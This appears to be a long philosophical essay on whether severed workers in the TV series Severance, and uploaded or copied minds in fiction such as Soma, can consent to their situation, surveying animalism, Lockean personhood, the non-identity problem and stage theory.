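The innie can impose other burdens on the outie. In season 1, episode 3, Mark watches a television interview with Natalie, Lumon's spokeswoman. The presenter asks her about a woman who became pregnant at work within a month after her company introduced severance. *Severance Season 1 Episode 3* (Metawitches, 2022) reports that Natalie suggests the woman come forward if she wants an honest conversation. The presenter asks how she could, when only her working self was there. Even if the innie had been willing, the outie would be carrying a child because of a decision she could not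 remember, and if the innie had not been, the outie could not tell anyone what had happened.

### A life that consists of giving birth

Severance also has customers who are not employees. In season 1, episode 5, Mark's sister, Devon, is in labour at a birthing retreat. In the most expensive cabin she meets a pregnant woman called Gabby, who says she is naming her third child William. When they meet again in a park in the next episode, Gabby shows no sign of recognising Devon, and the baby's name is Bradley. Devon begins to suspect that Gabby had herself severed for the birth. The second season supports her suspicion, since the cabin where the two Marks argue is at the same retreat.

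Gabby's innie may have woken for this birth alone, or for all three. Either way, she has experienced little besides labour. At Lumon, Mark could at least promise Helly that there was "a life to be had here", and he, Irving and Dylan all find friends and fall in love. Gabby's innie has no colleagues and can't expect to be awake next week. She had chosen a name for the baby, but apparently nobody used it. TV Fanatic's *Severance Season 1 Episode 7 Review* (2022) compares her to livestock, and Helly asked on her own first day whether she was livestock.

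But Gabby's choice is easier to sympathise with than Helena's. Women have long accepted drugs that dull the pain of childbirth, and some drugs also stop patients from remembering a procedure. If Gabby is one person throughout, she has chosen not to remember some painful hours. If her innie is somebody else, Gabby has created another woman to suffer in her place and has taken home the baby that woman delivered.

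Lumon takes severance further with Gemma, whom it holds prisoner. In season 2, episode 7, she passes through a series of rooms, and a different innie wakes in each one. One of them knows only visits to the dentist. Gemma's outie gains nothing from these visits, and her mouth is still sore afterward.

### What the makers have said

Erickson has said he got the idea while working in an office at a door company and wishing he could skip to the end of the day. Post45's *Unsevered Is Not a Word* (2024) describes the fantasy as having the benefits of a boring job without having to remember doing it. That is the outie's wish, but Erickson spends most of the first episode with the people who have to remember the work. Britt Lower, who plays Helly and Helena, spoke of building "two characters who were the same person" in an interview reposted as AUB's *Severances Britt Lower on Hellys Worst Nightmare*.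 She was describing how she prepared for the part, so her remark does not settle whether Helena could consent for Helly.

The series also leaves open whether a severed worker is really two beings or one troubled person whom Lumon has persuaded to feel divided. Michigan Public's *The 'Severance' finale asks* (2025) complains that the show hardly grapples with this question. That is a little harsh, since the characters often argue about it, but none of them has special knowledge of the answer.

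*Le tournage de la saison 3 de Severance est lancé* (Allard, 2026) reported at the end of July that filming of the third season had begun, and Adam Scott, who plays Mark, confirmed it on American television in August (SuperHeroHype, *Adam Scott Has Amazing News for Severance Fans After That Long Wait*, 2026). The season had no release date in late July. Begeek's *Severance saison 3* (2026) took a post by Ben Stiller, the director and executive producer, as a sign that the story might resume directly after the finale. If it does, the season will open with Mark's innie awake on the severed floor and Gemma on the other side of the door, waiting for his outie.

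## The view that there is one person and that person agreed

At the dinner party in *Severance*, Mark insists that there is no other Mark. If he is right, Lumon can argue that nobody consented on anyone else's behalf, because Mark just took a dull job and arranged not to remember it.

### Rights without memory

The lawyer Adam Adler makes this case in The Escapist's *Severance Law*, a column on whether severance could be legal. He sets aside the FDA, which would probably refuse to approve the implant, and asks whether there would be any other legal objection. Most legal disputes are between one person's rights and another's. Severance would raise that kind of dispute only if it created a second person, and Adler thinks it doesn't, because people do not get their rights from their memories. If they did, someone with dementia would have no rights, and someone with amnesia would legally be a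 new person. Forgetting a crime doesn't excuse it either, so a man who commits murder while on a drug that makes him forget it is still guilty the next morning.

If there is only one person, nobody can complain that the innie does all the work while the outie gets all the leisure. The remaining question is whether the government should stop someone from splitting her memories if she thinks it would make her happier. Adler says it should not. The law lets people climb El Capitan without a rope, and he thinks liberty includes choosing how to spread one's happiness over time.

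The comparison with dementia also supports Helly's case. A woman who has forgotten her earlier life keeps all her rights, so if Helly is Helena, Helly has every right that Helena has. The theory that best supports Helena's consent to the operation therefore also implies that Helena was wrong to tell Helly she was not a person, which was the reason Helena gave for refusing Helly's resignation.

The theory also makes Lumon's resignation form look absurd. The Connecticut Employment Law Blog (2025), written by an employment lawyer, describes the form, which appears in the second season and has a section for the outie to approve the innie's request. If innie and outie are one employee, she needs her own permission to resign. The lawyer calls the approval requirement plainly illegal, as forced labour.

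### Two decades of work, then retirement

Adler compares severance to working hard in order to retire early, which people can already do. Suppose a woman works through her twenties and thirties, takes no holidays, forms no relationships outside the office and then retires. She may be unhappy for twenty years, and because she spends nothing she may feel like a slave, but she is not one. Once retired, she may remember little of the work, and her leisure is not unfair to anyone. Adler thinks severed workers make the same trade, except that they switch twice a day instead of once in a lifetime.

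This works well as a defence of the outie. Nobody thinks a retired banker exploits her younger self by enjoying the money she earned, and it would be odd to say she starts exploiting her when she forgets the job.

It works less well for the innie. The banker forgets the work only after doing it, so at twenty-seven she knows what the money is for and can ask herself whether the house by the sea is still worth it. Helly has to work without knowing what Helena gets out of the arrangement, and as far as she can tell she will never retire.

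The banker can also resign. As Adler says, if she is still at her desk at thirty, it is because she concludes each day that the suffering is worth it. So his comparison supports a right to choose such a life, but not an employer's right to hold her to that choice.

Lumon could make the two cases more alike by telling innies more. Mark's innie might think eight hours of filing worth doing to give a widower some relief from grief, particularly if he believed he was the widower. But then Lumon would be relying on the innie's opinion of the arrangement, and it would have to let him go if he thought it a bad one.

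### The animal in the chair

Adler gives reasons to think that forgetting doesn't make a new person, but he does not explain what makes the severed worker one person. Animalism explains this by holding that each of us is a human animal and lasts exactly as long as that animal does. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Eric Olson (2003) defends the view with three premises: there is a human animal sitting in your chair, that animal is thinking, and you are the only thinking being in your chair. It follows that you are the animal.

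Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. Few people deny that human animals exist. Someone who denies that they think has to explain why a creature with a healthy human brain can't think when a dog can. If the animal thinks but is not you, then two beings are sitting in your chair having the same thoughts. You could never find out which one you were, because the animal would have as much reason as you to believe that it was the person.

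Most philosophers still reject animalism, mainly because of a thought experiment. If surgeons moved your cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, into another head, you would seem to go with it, while the animal stayed behind without it. Olson thinks it is easier to give up that intuition than any of his premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) describes another problem. Your head also seems to think, so a parallel argument would prove that you are a head. Animalists have replies, but not everybody accepts them. Neither objection does much to show that the innie is a separate person, because Mark's innie and outie share a head and a brain, and someone who thinks we are brains would also count one Mark.

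On Olson's view, the elevator changes nothing that matters to Mark's identity. Olson writes in *Précis of The Human Animal* (2008) that an organism lasts as long as its biological life continues, meaning the process that takes in new matter, expels waste and fights infection. This process continues on the severed floor, where Mark still digests his breakfast. Even the chip doesn't become part of him. In *To be human is to be animal*, Olson compares a brain implant to a bullet lodged in a shoulder, which is inside the animal but takes no part in its life.

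### Even and Odd

Almost twenty years before *Severance* began, Olson (2003), in *Was Jekyll Hyde?*, imagined a very similar case, in which a human being has two personalities that swap at midnight. Even, who is cheerful and likes smoking, is in control on even days, and Odd, who is sullen and hates smoking, is in control on odd days. Neither can recall what the other does, so Even learns about Odd only from witnesses and the mess in the bedroom. Olson argues that Even and Odd are one person, though many philosophers would say that two people share this body.

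If there were two people, Even would be awake at noon on an even day and Odd would not. If people are material things, a mental difference that large should come with a physical difference. But Even and Odd are made of the same matter, in the same place, with the same history. Olson concludes that they are one person, unless people are not material things. He admits that he has no good argument that people are material, though he expects most readers to believe it.

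Olson argues against two obvious ways to distinguish Even from Odd physically. The first is that they exist at different times. But nothing happens to Even at midnight that would normally end a person's existence. Olson compares him to someone with transient global amnesia, a real condition in which people temporarily lose access to their memories. If Even ceases to exist each midnight, such a patient would also cease to exist, a stranger would take her place, and the stranger would vanish when she recovered. The second is that Even and Odd are different parts of one brain. Then the rest of us would be parts of brains too, which Olson finds absurd.

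Mark should be an easier case than Even and Odd, because his two sides have much the same temperament. Olson would say that Helly still has the memory of recording Helena's video but cannot access it. The series gives this view some support, since Reghabi could not have rejoined Petey's memories if the operation had destroyed them.

Someone can reject animalism and still hold that there is only one person. Travis (2025), in *Persons Don't Disintegrate*, argues that an immaterial soul makes someone the same person over time, and that severance only fragments that person's mind. Travis would hold anyone who consents to the procedure responsible for what they later do in the severed state, much as a drunk is responsible for the damage he does. Outies might find this less welcome, because if there is only one Mark, he can claim credit for the job but also has to answer for anything his innie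 does there.

### The opposite answer for uploads

Animalism gives Lumon a defence that Logorhythms cannot use. Olson says you can't upload an animal any more than you can upload a brick. A builder could not move bricks to Australia by scanning them and having a colleague there download them, because moving a material thing means moving some matter. A scan may injure or kill the animal, but the animal stays where it is.

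So David Kim died in the scanner. His agreement might excuse the technicians who carried out the fatal procedure, but the upload that Logorhythms put to work was someone else, who had agreed to nothing. Mark Sarang, who killed himself in *Soma* to go on living as his copy, did not survive. Simon's copy, which wakes in another person's corpse, is not Simon either.

Animalism also explains why Miguel Acevedo was the man who went home and not the file. Psychological continuity gave no reason to identify him with one rather than the other, but only the man was the animal that lay down in the scanner. If animalism is right, however, Acevedo could not consent for his copies as himself, however carefully he handled the permissions. At most he could have consented as a kind of guardian.

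### Whether being the same person is enough

Olson does not think that how many people there are determines how to treat them. Gurba (2023) reports in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* that Olson and the philosopher David Shoemaker argue that numerical identity is irrelevant to moral responsibility and to concern for one's own future. Psychological continuity may matter for these instead. Gurba disagrees and argues that any account of our identity over time has ethical implications.

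An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why someone might side with Olson. Surgeons are about to put your brain into another man's head, and the resulting person will be in terrible pain unless one of you pays a large sum beforehand. According to animalism, the person in pain will be the other man, with your brain. You would probably still want to pay. If selfish concern can depend on the mind rather than the animal, perhaps the authority to accept suffering can too. Helena might then be the same animal as Helly without being entitled to volunteer her.

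Olson allows something similar for Even and Odd. He doubts that forgetting fully excuses Even, but accepts that Even might not be responsible on even days for what he did on odd days. A defender of Lumon who relies on Olson therefore needs a further argument that a person's agreement still binds him when he can't remember making it.

### What the column concedes

Adler does not defend severance as Lumon practises it. His column in The Escapist sets three limits.

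The first concerns misery. Adler thinks the government would have good reason to ban the procedure if severed people turned out to be overwhelmingly unhappy or mentally unstable, and he mentions the suicide attempt in the series. A ban would free Helly, but it would also end Mark, Irving and Dylan as they exist at work. Irving had to be talked into staying, while Dylan was horrified at the idea of leaving.

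Adler concedes much more with his second limit. He wants severed people to be able to switch at will and to prevent a switch. Under this rule, Helly's first attempt to leave by the stairwell would have worked, and Lumon could not have sent her back without her agreement. Adler says this would avoid most or all of the problems in the series, because the two sides would have to cooperate.

But they might not cooperate. Helena could keep walking in and Helly could keep walking out, each using the same right. An innie who can block a switch also never has to go home. When Mark's innie runs back to Helly in the finale, Adler's rule would let him stay as long as he liked, even if that harmed the outie's marriage. Adler accepts that if most people failed to cooperate with themselves, that would be a good reason to ban severance. Under his rule, the outie's signature is enough for a worker's first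 entry, but after that the innie has to be willing to stay.

Adler's third limit concerns personalities that grow apart. He imagines a baby whom surgeons sever at birth and who spends even-numbered days with one set of parents and odd-numbered days with another. By twenty, he thinks, there might be two people, each with rights and perhaps with an equal share of the body. Olson tells nearly the same story, about Even and Odd, and gives the opposite answer. Adler can't use animalism to support his claim that there is one person and also keep this limit. If personality can eventually make two people out of one, then psychology matters to how many people there are, and it is hard to say why Mark's innie, who loves a different woman from his outie and wants a different life, hasn't already become someone else.

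Adler's remedy would not help the innie either. Adler expects that the law would test how far the two personalities have diverged, and that severed people would be told to stop switching if there is a risk of divergence. The outie would presumably keep the body, so an innie who was close to having rights of his own would never wake up again.

So Adler gives Helly nearly everything she asks for in the first season, when she only wants to get out. He offers less to innies who want to go on living.

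### Two standpoints in one body

Someone can accept that the innie and outie are one animal and still deny that the outie's choice affects only the outie. Kreuder (2022), in *“Severance,” Identity and Work*, grants that they share one body and one brain, but thinks the operation arguably creates a new person, who then spends her whole life under an employer's control. This relies on John Locke's distinction between a human animal and a person.

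Some conjoined twins, who have two heads and two necks on a single torso, make the distinction hard to dismiss. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that they are two people but only one animal. If one twin signed a consent form for an operation on the torso, a surgeon could not take the signature as the other's agreement. Olson can answer that severance is different, because the twins have separate brains while an innie and outie share one. Split-brain patients, whose hemispheres surgeons have disconnected, are a closer but disputed comparison. Madden's *Personal Identity and the Self* (2024) treats both kinds of case as challenges to animalism.

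One of Olson's own examples may be more awkward for Lumon, because it involves only one person. Psychologists tell a hypnotised woman that she will feel no pain, then put her hand in ice water for several minutes. She sits patiently and says she is comfortable, while her other hand, which she can't see, may write that she is in pain. Olson uses the case to show that one person's mind can be divided in this way. But a psychologist who read the note would have a good reason to take her hand out of the water, even though she had agreed to the experiment and still said she felt fine.

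## The view that the copy is a new person for whom no one could agree

John Locke would have accepted that a single human animal sits at Mark's desk and drives Mark's car home, but he would have denied that this determines how many people are involved.

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, used "man" for a living human body, which stays the same man for as long as one continuous life organises the matter passing through it. He used "person" for a thinking being that can reflect on itself, and held that a person extends back as far as her consciousness does, so someone who can be conscious of a past action as her own is the person who did it. Bertha Alvarez Manninen, a philosopher who teaches this distinction with clips from *Severance*, writes on the Blog of the APA that it often confuses students, because man and person normally coincide. In the show, Dylan's innie and outie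 share an organism, so they are the same man, but they share no memories, so they are two persons.

Locke imagined two consciousnesses that use one body without communicating, one by day and the other by night, and asked whether they would not be "two as distinct Persons, as Socrates and Plato". *Severance* has nearly the same arrangement. Helly's consciousness reaches back to the table she woke up on, but not to Helena recording her statement for the camera, so by Locke's test somebody else made that statement. Olson would reply that the memory is still somewhere in Helly's brain, but for Locke that makes no difference while she cannot access it.

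Locke's test gives little support to the view that a copy is a new person. Miguel Acevedo's copy remembers everything up to the scan, so its consciousness reaches back to the man who agreed, and some philosophers conclude that the copy agreed too. Those who think the copy is someone new usually rely on branching, since Acevedo's millions of copies cannot all be him.

### Davis's argument

Jeremy Davis, a philosopher at the University of Georgia, argues against severance on the grounds that the innie is a new person. In *Severed Minds*, written for The Philosophers' Magazine soon after the first season, he infers that innies and outies are different people because they have separate memories, desires and relationships by design. Only the outie chose the operation. Davis thinks this choice belongs with the ethics of having children rather than with decisions about one's own body, because the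 outie has brought somebody into existence, in this case a middle-aged person confined to an office.

Davis then adds a moral principle that nobody should create a person who will have no autonomy and whose life will not be worth living. Most parents satisfy this easily, but he argues that outies do not. Innies cannot leave, control almost nothing about their work, and have no room for hobbies or projects. When a colleague resigns, they lose that colleague for good. Since all of this follows from the procedure itself, Davis concludes that undergoing severance is wrong whichever company offers it.

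His first step slightly overstates the case. He writes of a total lack of psychological continuity, but Helly keeps Helena's language, general knowledge and temper. He would do better to say that she has lost enough continuity to count as a new person, since she has no life history and wants the opposite of what Helena wants.

The claim that an innie's life is not worth living is harder to defend. Davis grants that Irving and Dylan often seem happy, but appeals to theories of well-being on which a contented life can still go badly. However, a life can go badly and still be well worth living. In the second season, Mark's innie tells his outie that his life has not been a nightmare, and at the end of the season he runs back to it. Davis's description fits Gabby's innie far better, since she seems to have experienced little except childbirth.

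As Davis words it, the principle condemns creating a life that is both unfree and not worth living, so it may not cover Mark's innie. Davis also argues more simply, in the same article, that innies are "a kind of slave to their outie" and that it is wrong to create a slave. This argument does cover Mark's innie because it doesn't depend on how unhappy the slave is, and nothing in the second season weakens it.

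On this view, if resigning ends the innie's life, an outie who resigns out of remorse kills an innocent person, possibly one who wants to live. Davis notes this problem but does not resolve it.

### Whether the original can act as proxy

If Helly is a different person from Helena, Helena's signature can count only as proxy consent. Medicine has two standards for judging a proxy's decision. *Substituted judgment* requires the proxy to choose what the patient would have chosen, based on her values and anything she said about it, so it suits patients who once had opinions about their care. The *best interests* standard requires the proxy to choose whatever would be best for the patient, and it suits patients who have never had such opinions, such as small children.

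Mark's outie fails the first standard. He gets a salary, a subsidised house and eight hours a day without grief, while the innie does the work. Benefiting from the arrangement doesn't necessarily disqualify him, since parents also have children partly for their own sake. But none of his reasons for taking the job concerned the innie. He told a dinner party that there was no other Mark, so he could hardly have considered the innie's interests.

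Other originals had better intentions for their copies. The crew members in *Soma* meant their copies to have a pleasant life on the ARK. David Kim presumably hoped his upload would stay with his family. If he could act as its guardian at all, he could have permitted that, but not the confinement or the wiped memory, and there is no sign that he tried to permit either.

Substituted judgment fails for the innie because she has no earlier opinions to consult. Helena's opinions turned out to be a poor guide, because Helly has Helena's temperament but none of her reasons, and she tried to leave on her first morning. A copy, however, has all of the original's values on its first day, so nobody is better placed than the original to say what it would accept. But the original must be asked about waking up as the file, not just about being scanned and going home. If Acevedo had been asked this in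 2031, he might well have put up with a week of experiments for the sake of neurology. It is hard to believe he would have accepted menial work for strangers who lied to him about the date.

Both standards were made for a patient who exists but cannot answer. Helly did not exist when Helena signed, so there was no one to represent. Once Helly existed, a few hours later, she could speak for herself.

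### A committee instead

In *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt discusses "mindclones", her word for digital copies of a person, and "bemans", digital minds that have no original. Neither can agree to be created, but Rothblatt answers that nobody can, and that a right to decide whether to be born makes no sense because a person would have to exist to use it. She argues that someone else must therefore consent, as parents do for a baby. For a digital mind, she proposes an ethics committee like those that review medical research, or a guardian such as an attorney. Whoever consents must have the new mind's best interests at heart and must not care mainly about the success of the experiment.

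The committee would give its permission in stages. Engineers would first build and test the mind's ability to reason, then its emotions, and then its memories. Instruments would measure the emotions while nobody was there to feel them. The last step, connecting these parts, would produce a conscious subject. The committee would first allow a small part of the connection for a short time, then more if the mind had shown no pain or fear. If something went wrong, the engineers would put the mind to sleep. Rothblatt compares this gradual process to drug testing, which starts with a very small dose given briefly to a healthy volunteer.

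That comparison supports her caution better than it supports her account of consent, because the healthy volunteer has agreed to take the drug. Her stages also require a mind that can be divided into parts, but the scans in "Lena" and *Soma* record a whole brain, and running one wakes the entire person at once.

A committee would remove the conflict of interest that disqualifies Mark's outie. But a guardian who must serve the new mind's interests could hardly hire it out for decades of unpaid work, so Logorhythms would gain little from applying to one. Rothblatt expects the first mindclones to get hardly any formal protection, because regulators will assume they are "just code". She also argues that a mindclone is the same person as its original, so the original's request is consent enough and copies would not need a committee.

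### A contract the copy did not sign

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) discuss whom to upload first, and they take the donor's consent very seriously. Candidates would be between twenty-one and sixty-five, and the finalists would live with the research team for as long as the project could afford, partly to give anyone with doubts time to back out. The three researchers also suggest seeking consent from the donor's family, whose secrets the upload would remember.

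They plan no similar step for the upload, or "emulation", although they expect it to have its own experiences and develop separately from the donor. They look forward to many copies of one mind working on a problem without lunch breaks or naps. They wait until their conclusion to ask, without answering, whether an emulation would be legally responsible for a contract "that it had no part in signing", and whether it would be ethical to terminate one that stopped work because it no longer saw the point.

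If the emulation is a new person, the original's consent does not bind it. A man can promise researchers his own labour, and he might promise to compensate them if his copy is unwilling, but he cannot owe them someone else's labour. If the copy refuses, the researchers may have a claim against him but have none against the copy, just as an employer who had paid a father for his daughter's future work would have no claim against the daughter.

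Terminating the copy for refusing would then be killing a person who had broken no promise.

### What the innie would have had otherwise

Lumon could drop the subject of consent and ask what Helly has lost. Without the operation she would not exist.

This is a form of the *non-identity problem*, which Derek Parfit made famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes one of his cases, in which a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a baby. Most people think she should wait, because she will give her child a bad start in life. But if she waits several years, she will conceive from a different egg and have a different child. The child she has now could not have had a better start, because otherwise he would never have existed. If his life is worth living, it seems she has not made him worse off. Many people also find it natural to think that an act can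 be wrong only if it is bad for somebody. Together, these claims imply that the girl did nothing wrong, and that nobody does wrong by creating a person with a hard life, provided that life is worth living and could not have been better.

The same reasoning seems to clear Helena. Without the surgery, Helly would not have been free, because she would not have existed. The defence works best for innies who like their lives, who are also the ones Davis has most trouble with.

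The fourteen-year-old could not have given that particular child an older mother, but Lumon could have created Helly and treated her better. Lumon may object that it would never have paid for the surgery except to get a worker. An earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply to this kind of excuse. If a man shoots you in the arm, and would otherwise have shot you in the heart, he has still made you worse off, because he could have done neither.

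Creation and treatment are even easier to separate for copies. The same scan can be started in a pleasant simulation or put straight to office work. So the non-identity problem excuses at most the decision to start the copy, and whoever then sets it to work needs another excuse.

### The couple who sold their child

Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) describes a case in which the creators cannot treat the child better later. A couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand him over at birth as a slave for $50,000. In the version in Kazez's *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), the couple want to buy a yacht, and the master turns out to be fairly enlightened. The boy says that his life is worth living and does not wish he had never been born. The contract leaves the couple no way to free him, legal or illegal. If they had turned it down, they would have conceived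 at some other moment or not at all, and he would never have existed.

Kavka still thought the couple's behaviour outrageous. Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, finds two explanations in Kavka's paper. One is that the boy's life falls below a minimum that everyone's life ought to reach. The other is that the couple use their power over whether he exists to extort an unfair price. If they could bargain with him before his conception, he might agree to be a slave because he would otherwise never exist, but the bargain would still be unfair. Rendall compares the couple to someone who finds water in a drought and sells it at an extortionate price. The buyers agree to the sale and are better off for it, but the seller still exploits them.

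Parfit suggested that when someone doesn't regret what was done to him, we might treat him as having waived his right. Surgeons similarly presume a waiver when an unconscious patient needs urgent heart surgery, and nobody thinks they violate his right not to be cut open. But an imagined waiver is a sort of proxy consent, so it matters who imagines it. The surgeon acts for the patient's sake, while the couple would be waiving the boy's freedom on his behalf and keeping the money.

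Another philosopher, David Boonin, accepts the conclusion that most people resist, that the couple did nothing wrong. He thinks we misjudge the case because people with hard lives have usually been made worse off by somebody, so we react as if this boy had been too. The encyclopedia objects that philosophers have clearly understood the difference between having a hard life and being made worse off for decades, and still think such choices are wrong. This objection isn't conclusive, because a mistaken reaction can persist after we understand the mistake, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after we measure them.

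Even if Boonin is right about the couple, he has not shown that the master did nothing wrong. The boy already exists when the master receives him, and would still exist if the master freed him. Logorhythms is in the master's position. Once David's upload was running, the company could have told Ellen and let the upload go home. The upload owed its existence to the company's scanner, but that gave the company no more of an excuse than Prasad had.

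Lumon's case is a little different, because an innie cannot simply leave. To go on existing, an innie needs waking hours, which have to come out of her outie's life. But Lumon can wake innies anywhere, as Dylan discovered in his own home, so it could give them an afternoon by the sea if their outies would give up that time. Like the couple, Helena created Helly for her own purposes, and like the master, she refused to let her go when Helly tried to resign.

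The charge of exploitation also applies to the right people. If two slaves with no hope of escape have a child who is bound to be a slave, hardly anyone would accuse them of exploiting him, because they take nothing from him. David likewise took nothing from his upload, so the charge does not apply to him.

### Burdens nobody agreed to

Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that people who create someone bear some responsibility for harming that person, even if they aren't paid to do it. In her best-known example, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you. You are richer overall, but you have still been harmed. Shiffrin holds that a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm without his consent if that is the only way to save him from something worse, but not to make him rich.

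Shiffrin thinks having a child is more like dropping the gold. A child who is never created does not suffer from lacking a life, so creating her does not save her from any harm. It gives her benefits, but also pain, effort and eventually death, all without her consent. Shiffrin concludes that having children is less innocent than most people suppose, and that parents may owe their children something for the burdens, but she does not conclude that people should stop having children.

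If David's upload is a new person, then David died and someone else received a life with burdens attached. Uploading the dying man therefore can't be defended as a rescue, which would have justified a good deal of harm along the way.

Shiffrin's argument applies to every parent, so it cannot by itself show that Helena did anything worse than an ordinary mother. The difference has to come from the size of the burden and the chance of escaping it. Helena refused to let Helly leave the office, whereas parents expect their children to leave home one day.

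The argument is also weaker for copies than for babies. Part of Shiffrin's worry is that our guesses about what a future child would agree to aren't based on facts about that particular child, whereas an original can base his guess on nearly everything about his copy.

### A copy whose life is good

At the end of *Soma*, a new Simon wakes in sunlight aboard the ARK. Suppose he has friends there and is glad to be alive. Davis's principle gives no reason against creating him, since he is free and his life is worth living. He is also above the "decent minimum" that the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock thinks every child is owed, a reasonable prospect of things like pleasure, learning and relationships. Nobody exploited him, because the Simon who agreed to the copying gained nothing from it and was left on the sea floor.

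Shiffrin would say that the copy still has a complaint, though a modest one, because he is in a satellite he cannot leave and nobody asked him. At most, Catherine owes him help and an honest explanation. It would be strange for him to say that she should have launched without him.

Another reply to the non-identity problem judges creators by their attitude. David Wasserman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, thinks that a parent who weighs a child's likely hardships against the good in the child's life may go ahead without wronging the child, but a parent who never considers this does wrong, even if the child is equally well off. Several of the ARK's volunteers fall short of this standard. Ian Pedersen agreed to be scanned because it was at least something to do. Robin Bass thought the project was very important, but that is not quite the same as thinking about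 the copy who would have to live in it.

A copy's contentment does not give anyone the right to make it work. James Woodward imagined an airline agent who refuses to sell a man called Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board, so the refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still wronged him. An innie with a good job and good friends may be just as glad of how things turned out, and can still object that Lumon never asked before putting her to work.

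## The view that the copy also agreed, because it shares the original's past

Miguel Acevedo's copy remembers volunteering to be scanned, and if asked whether it had agreed, it would say yes. If every copy is a new person, that answer is false, however clear the memory. Several philosophers have developed theories on which the answer is true. If they are right, nobody needed to consent on the copy's behalf.

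Acevedo's "signature" here means whatever he agreed to before the scan, and the question is who can truthfully say "I signed". The answers assume that a scan can carry psychological continuity from a brain to a computer.

### Two people who share a past

In "Survival and Identity" (1976), David Lewis holds that a person extends through time much as a road extends through space, so that one part of her exists on Monday and another on Tuesday. He calls very brief parts *person-stages*. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), he describes a stage as a physical object that walks, talks, thinks and has beliefs, like a person, but appears abruptly and is soon gone. Psychological continuity and connectedness join the stages of one person. As Gilmore explains in *Homunculi are people too!*, Lewis defines a person as a *maximal* collection of stages joined in this way, one that leaves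 out no stage that is joined to all the others. Similarly, a train consists of all the cars coupled together, so its front half is not a second train.

After a non-destructive scan, this definition picks out two people. One consists of Acevedo's stages up to the scan plus those of the man who went home, and the other consists of the same early stages plus those of the copy. The later stages of the man and the copy can't belong to one person, because neither remembers or carries out the other's plans. But both people include the stage that signed, so both of them signed.

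If the copy also agreed, two people were lying in the scanner. Operators eventually ran millions of copies, so the view implies that millions of people were lying there and that their number depended on what strangers did decades later. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

Lewis tried to make this view less strange by changing how we count. If two roads merge where a woman has to cross them, we tell her that she has one road to cross. He thought we can likewise count people who share their present stage as one. Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, doesn't think this is counting. He argues that if you were alone in your room and someone telephoned to say that two people were there, but only one "counting by identity-at-the-present-time", you would suspect double talk. He also asks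 whether one of the two is hiding under the bed, and why, if each weighs 150 pounds, they don't weigh 300 pounds together. Lewis can answer that they overlap, but Sider prefers a theory that doesn't need this answer.

### "I was the man who signed"

Sider accepts that stages exist but thinks each of us *is* a stage, not a long chain of stages. This seems to imply that nobody has ever done anything, since a momentary stage did not exist earlier. Sider replies that "Ted was once a boy" is true if some earlier stage was a boy and is linked to Ted by whatever relation makes stages part of one life. Acevedo's copy can say "I signed" on the same grounds, because an earlier stage signed and psychological continuity links that stage to the copy.

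An obvious objection is that somebody else did the signing. Sider grants that the copy would be wrong to say "I *am* the man who signed", but holds that it can truly say "I *was* the man who signed", which he thinks is what people mean anyway. He borrows his defence from a dispute about possibility. Lewis held that Hubert Humphrey might have won an election he lost because someone very like him wins it in another possible world. Saul Kripke objected that Humphrey would not care about this other man's victory. Lewis answered that the other man only helps explain what makes the claim true, and that Humphrey himself still might have won. Similarly, the earlier stage helps explain how the copy signed, but the copy itself has the property of having signed.

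The man who went home signed in exactly the same sense as the copy, so anyone who tells the copy that its signature was really someone else's has to say the same to him. Some readers will find this analysis too clever, and Sider admits that it has drawbacks.

Sider's theory also helps the laboratory in a way that Lewis's does not, because it implies that if Acevedo agreed to the work, he agreed to it for himself. Sider imagines that he will divide into Fred, who will be tortured, and Ed, who will lie in the sun in Hawaii. Before the division there is one person, who can truly say "I will be Fred" and "I will be Ed", but not "I will be someone who is both Fred and Ed". Likewise, on this theory, Acevedo in the scanner was one man who would go home and would also do menial work for strangers.

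However, Sider leaves open which relation connects the stages of a single life. If it is bodily continuity, Acevedo's copy never signed anything, while Helly, who has Helena's body, agreed to her own severance. The stage theory supports the view that the copy agreed only if it is combined with a psychological account of identity.

### Neither branch comes first

Keith Wiley, a board member of the uploading organisation Carboncopies, defends a similar conclusion for uploads. In *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (2023), he criticises the usual description of a non-destructive scan, in which *you* stay in your body while a copy wakes up elsewhere with your memories. He thinks this description assumes what it is supposed to prove, because it reserves the word "you" for the biological person from the start.

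People tend to trust the description because they imagine looking out through the same eyes before and after the scan. Wiley suggests swapping what the two see. The upload wakes in a simulated room identical to the laboratory, while the person on the bed wears a virtual reality headset that suddenly shows a different place. The upload's experience is now continuous, and the biological person seems to have been teleported, but nobody would conclude that the upload had become the original. Wiley infers that neither could be certain from experience alone which one he was, so neither is entitled to call the other a mere copy. He compares the scan to a cell dividing, which leaves two cells with an equal claim to descend from the first.

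A long interruption doesn't weaken the claim either. Wiley describes patients who nearly froze and later revived, including one whose brain fell below 14°C. Neurons stop firing at about 21°C, so for an hour she had no brain activity that supports thought, yet nobody took her for a new person when she woke. If that hour made no difference, it is hard to see why almost ninety years on a disk should mean that Simon Jarrett's copy didn't agree to what Simon agreed to before his scan.

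Wiley allows for two branches by giving up the idea that personal identity works like identity in mathematics. He treats it as a relation that runs only backwards, from a later person to an earlier one. Both the man and the copy can therefore say "I was Acevedo", but this doesn't settle whether they are the same person. He calls the question of who you will become "essentially a nonsense question".

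That is awkward for consent, which concerns the future. A patient can agree to a painful operation because she is the one who will feel the pain. If Wiley is right, Acevedo could not sensibly ask whether he would be the one at work in 2060, only how the people at work then would feel about him. The copy can say that it signed, but signing was less like accepting a burden for oneself than it first seemed.

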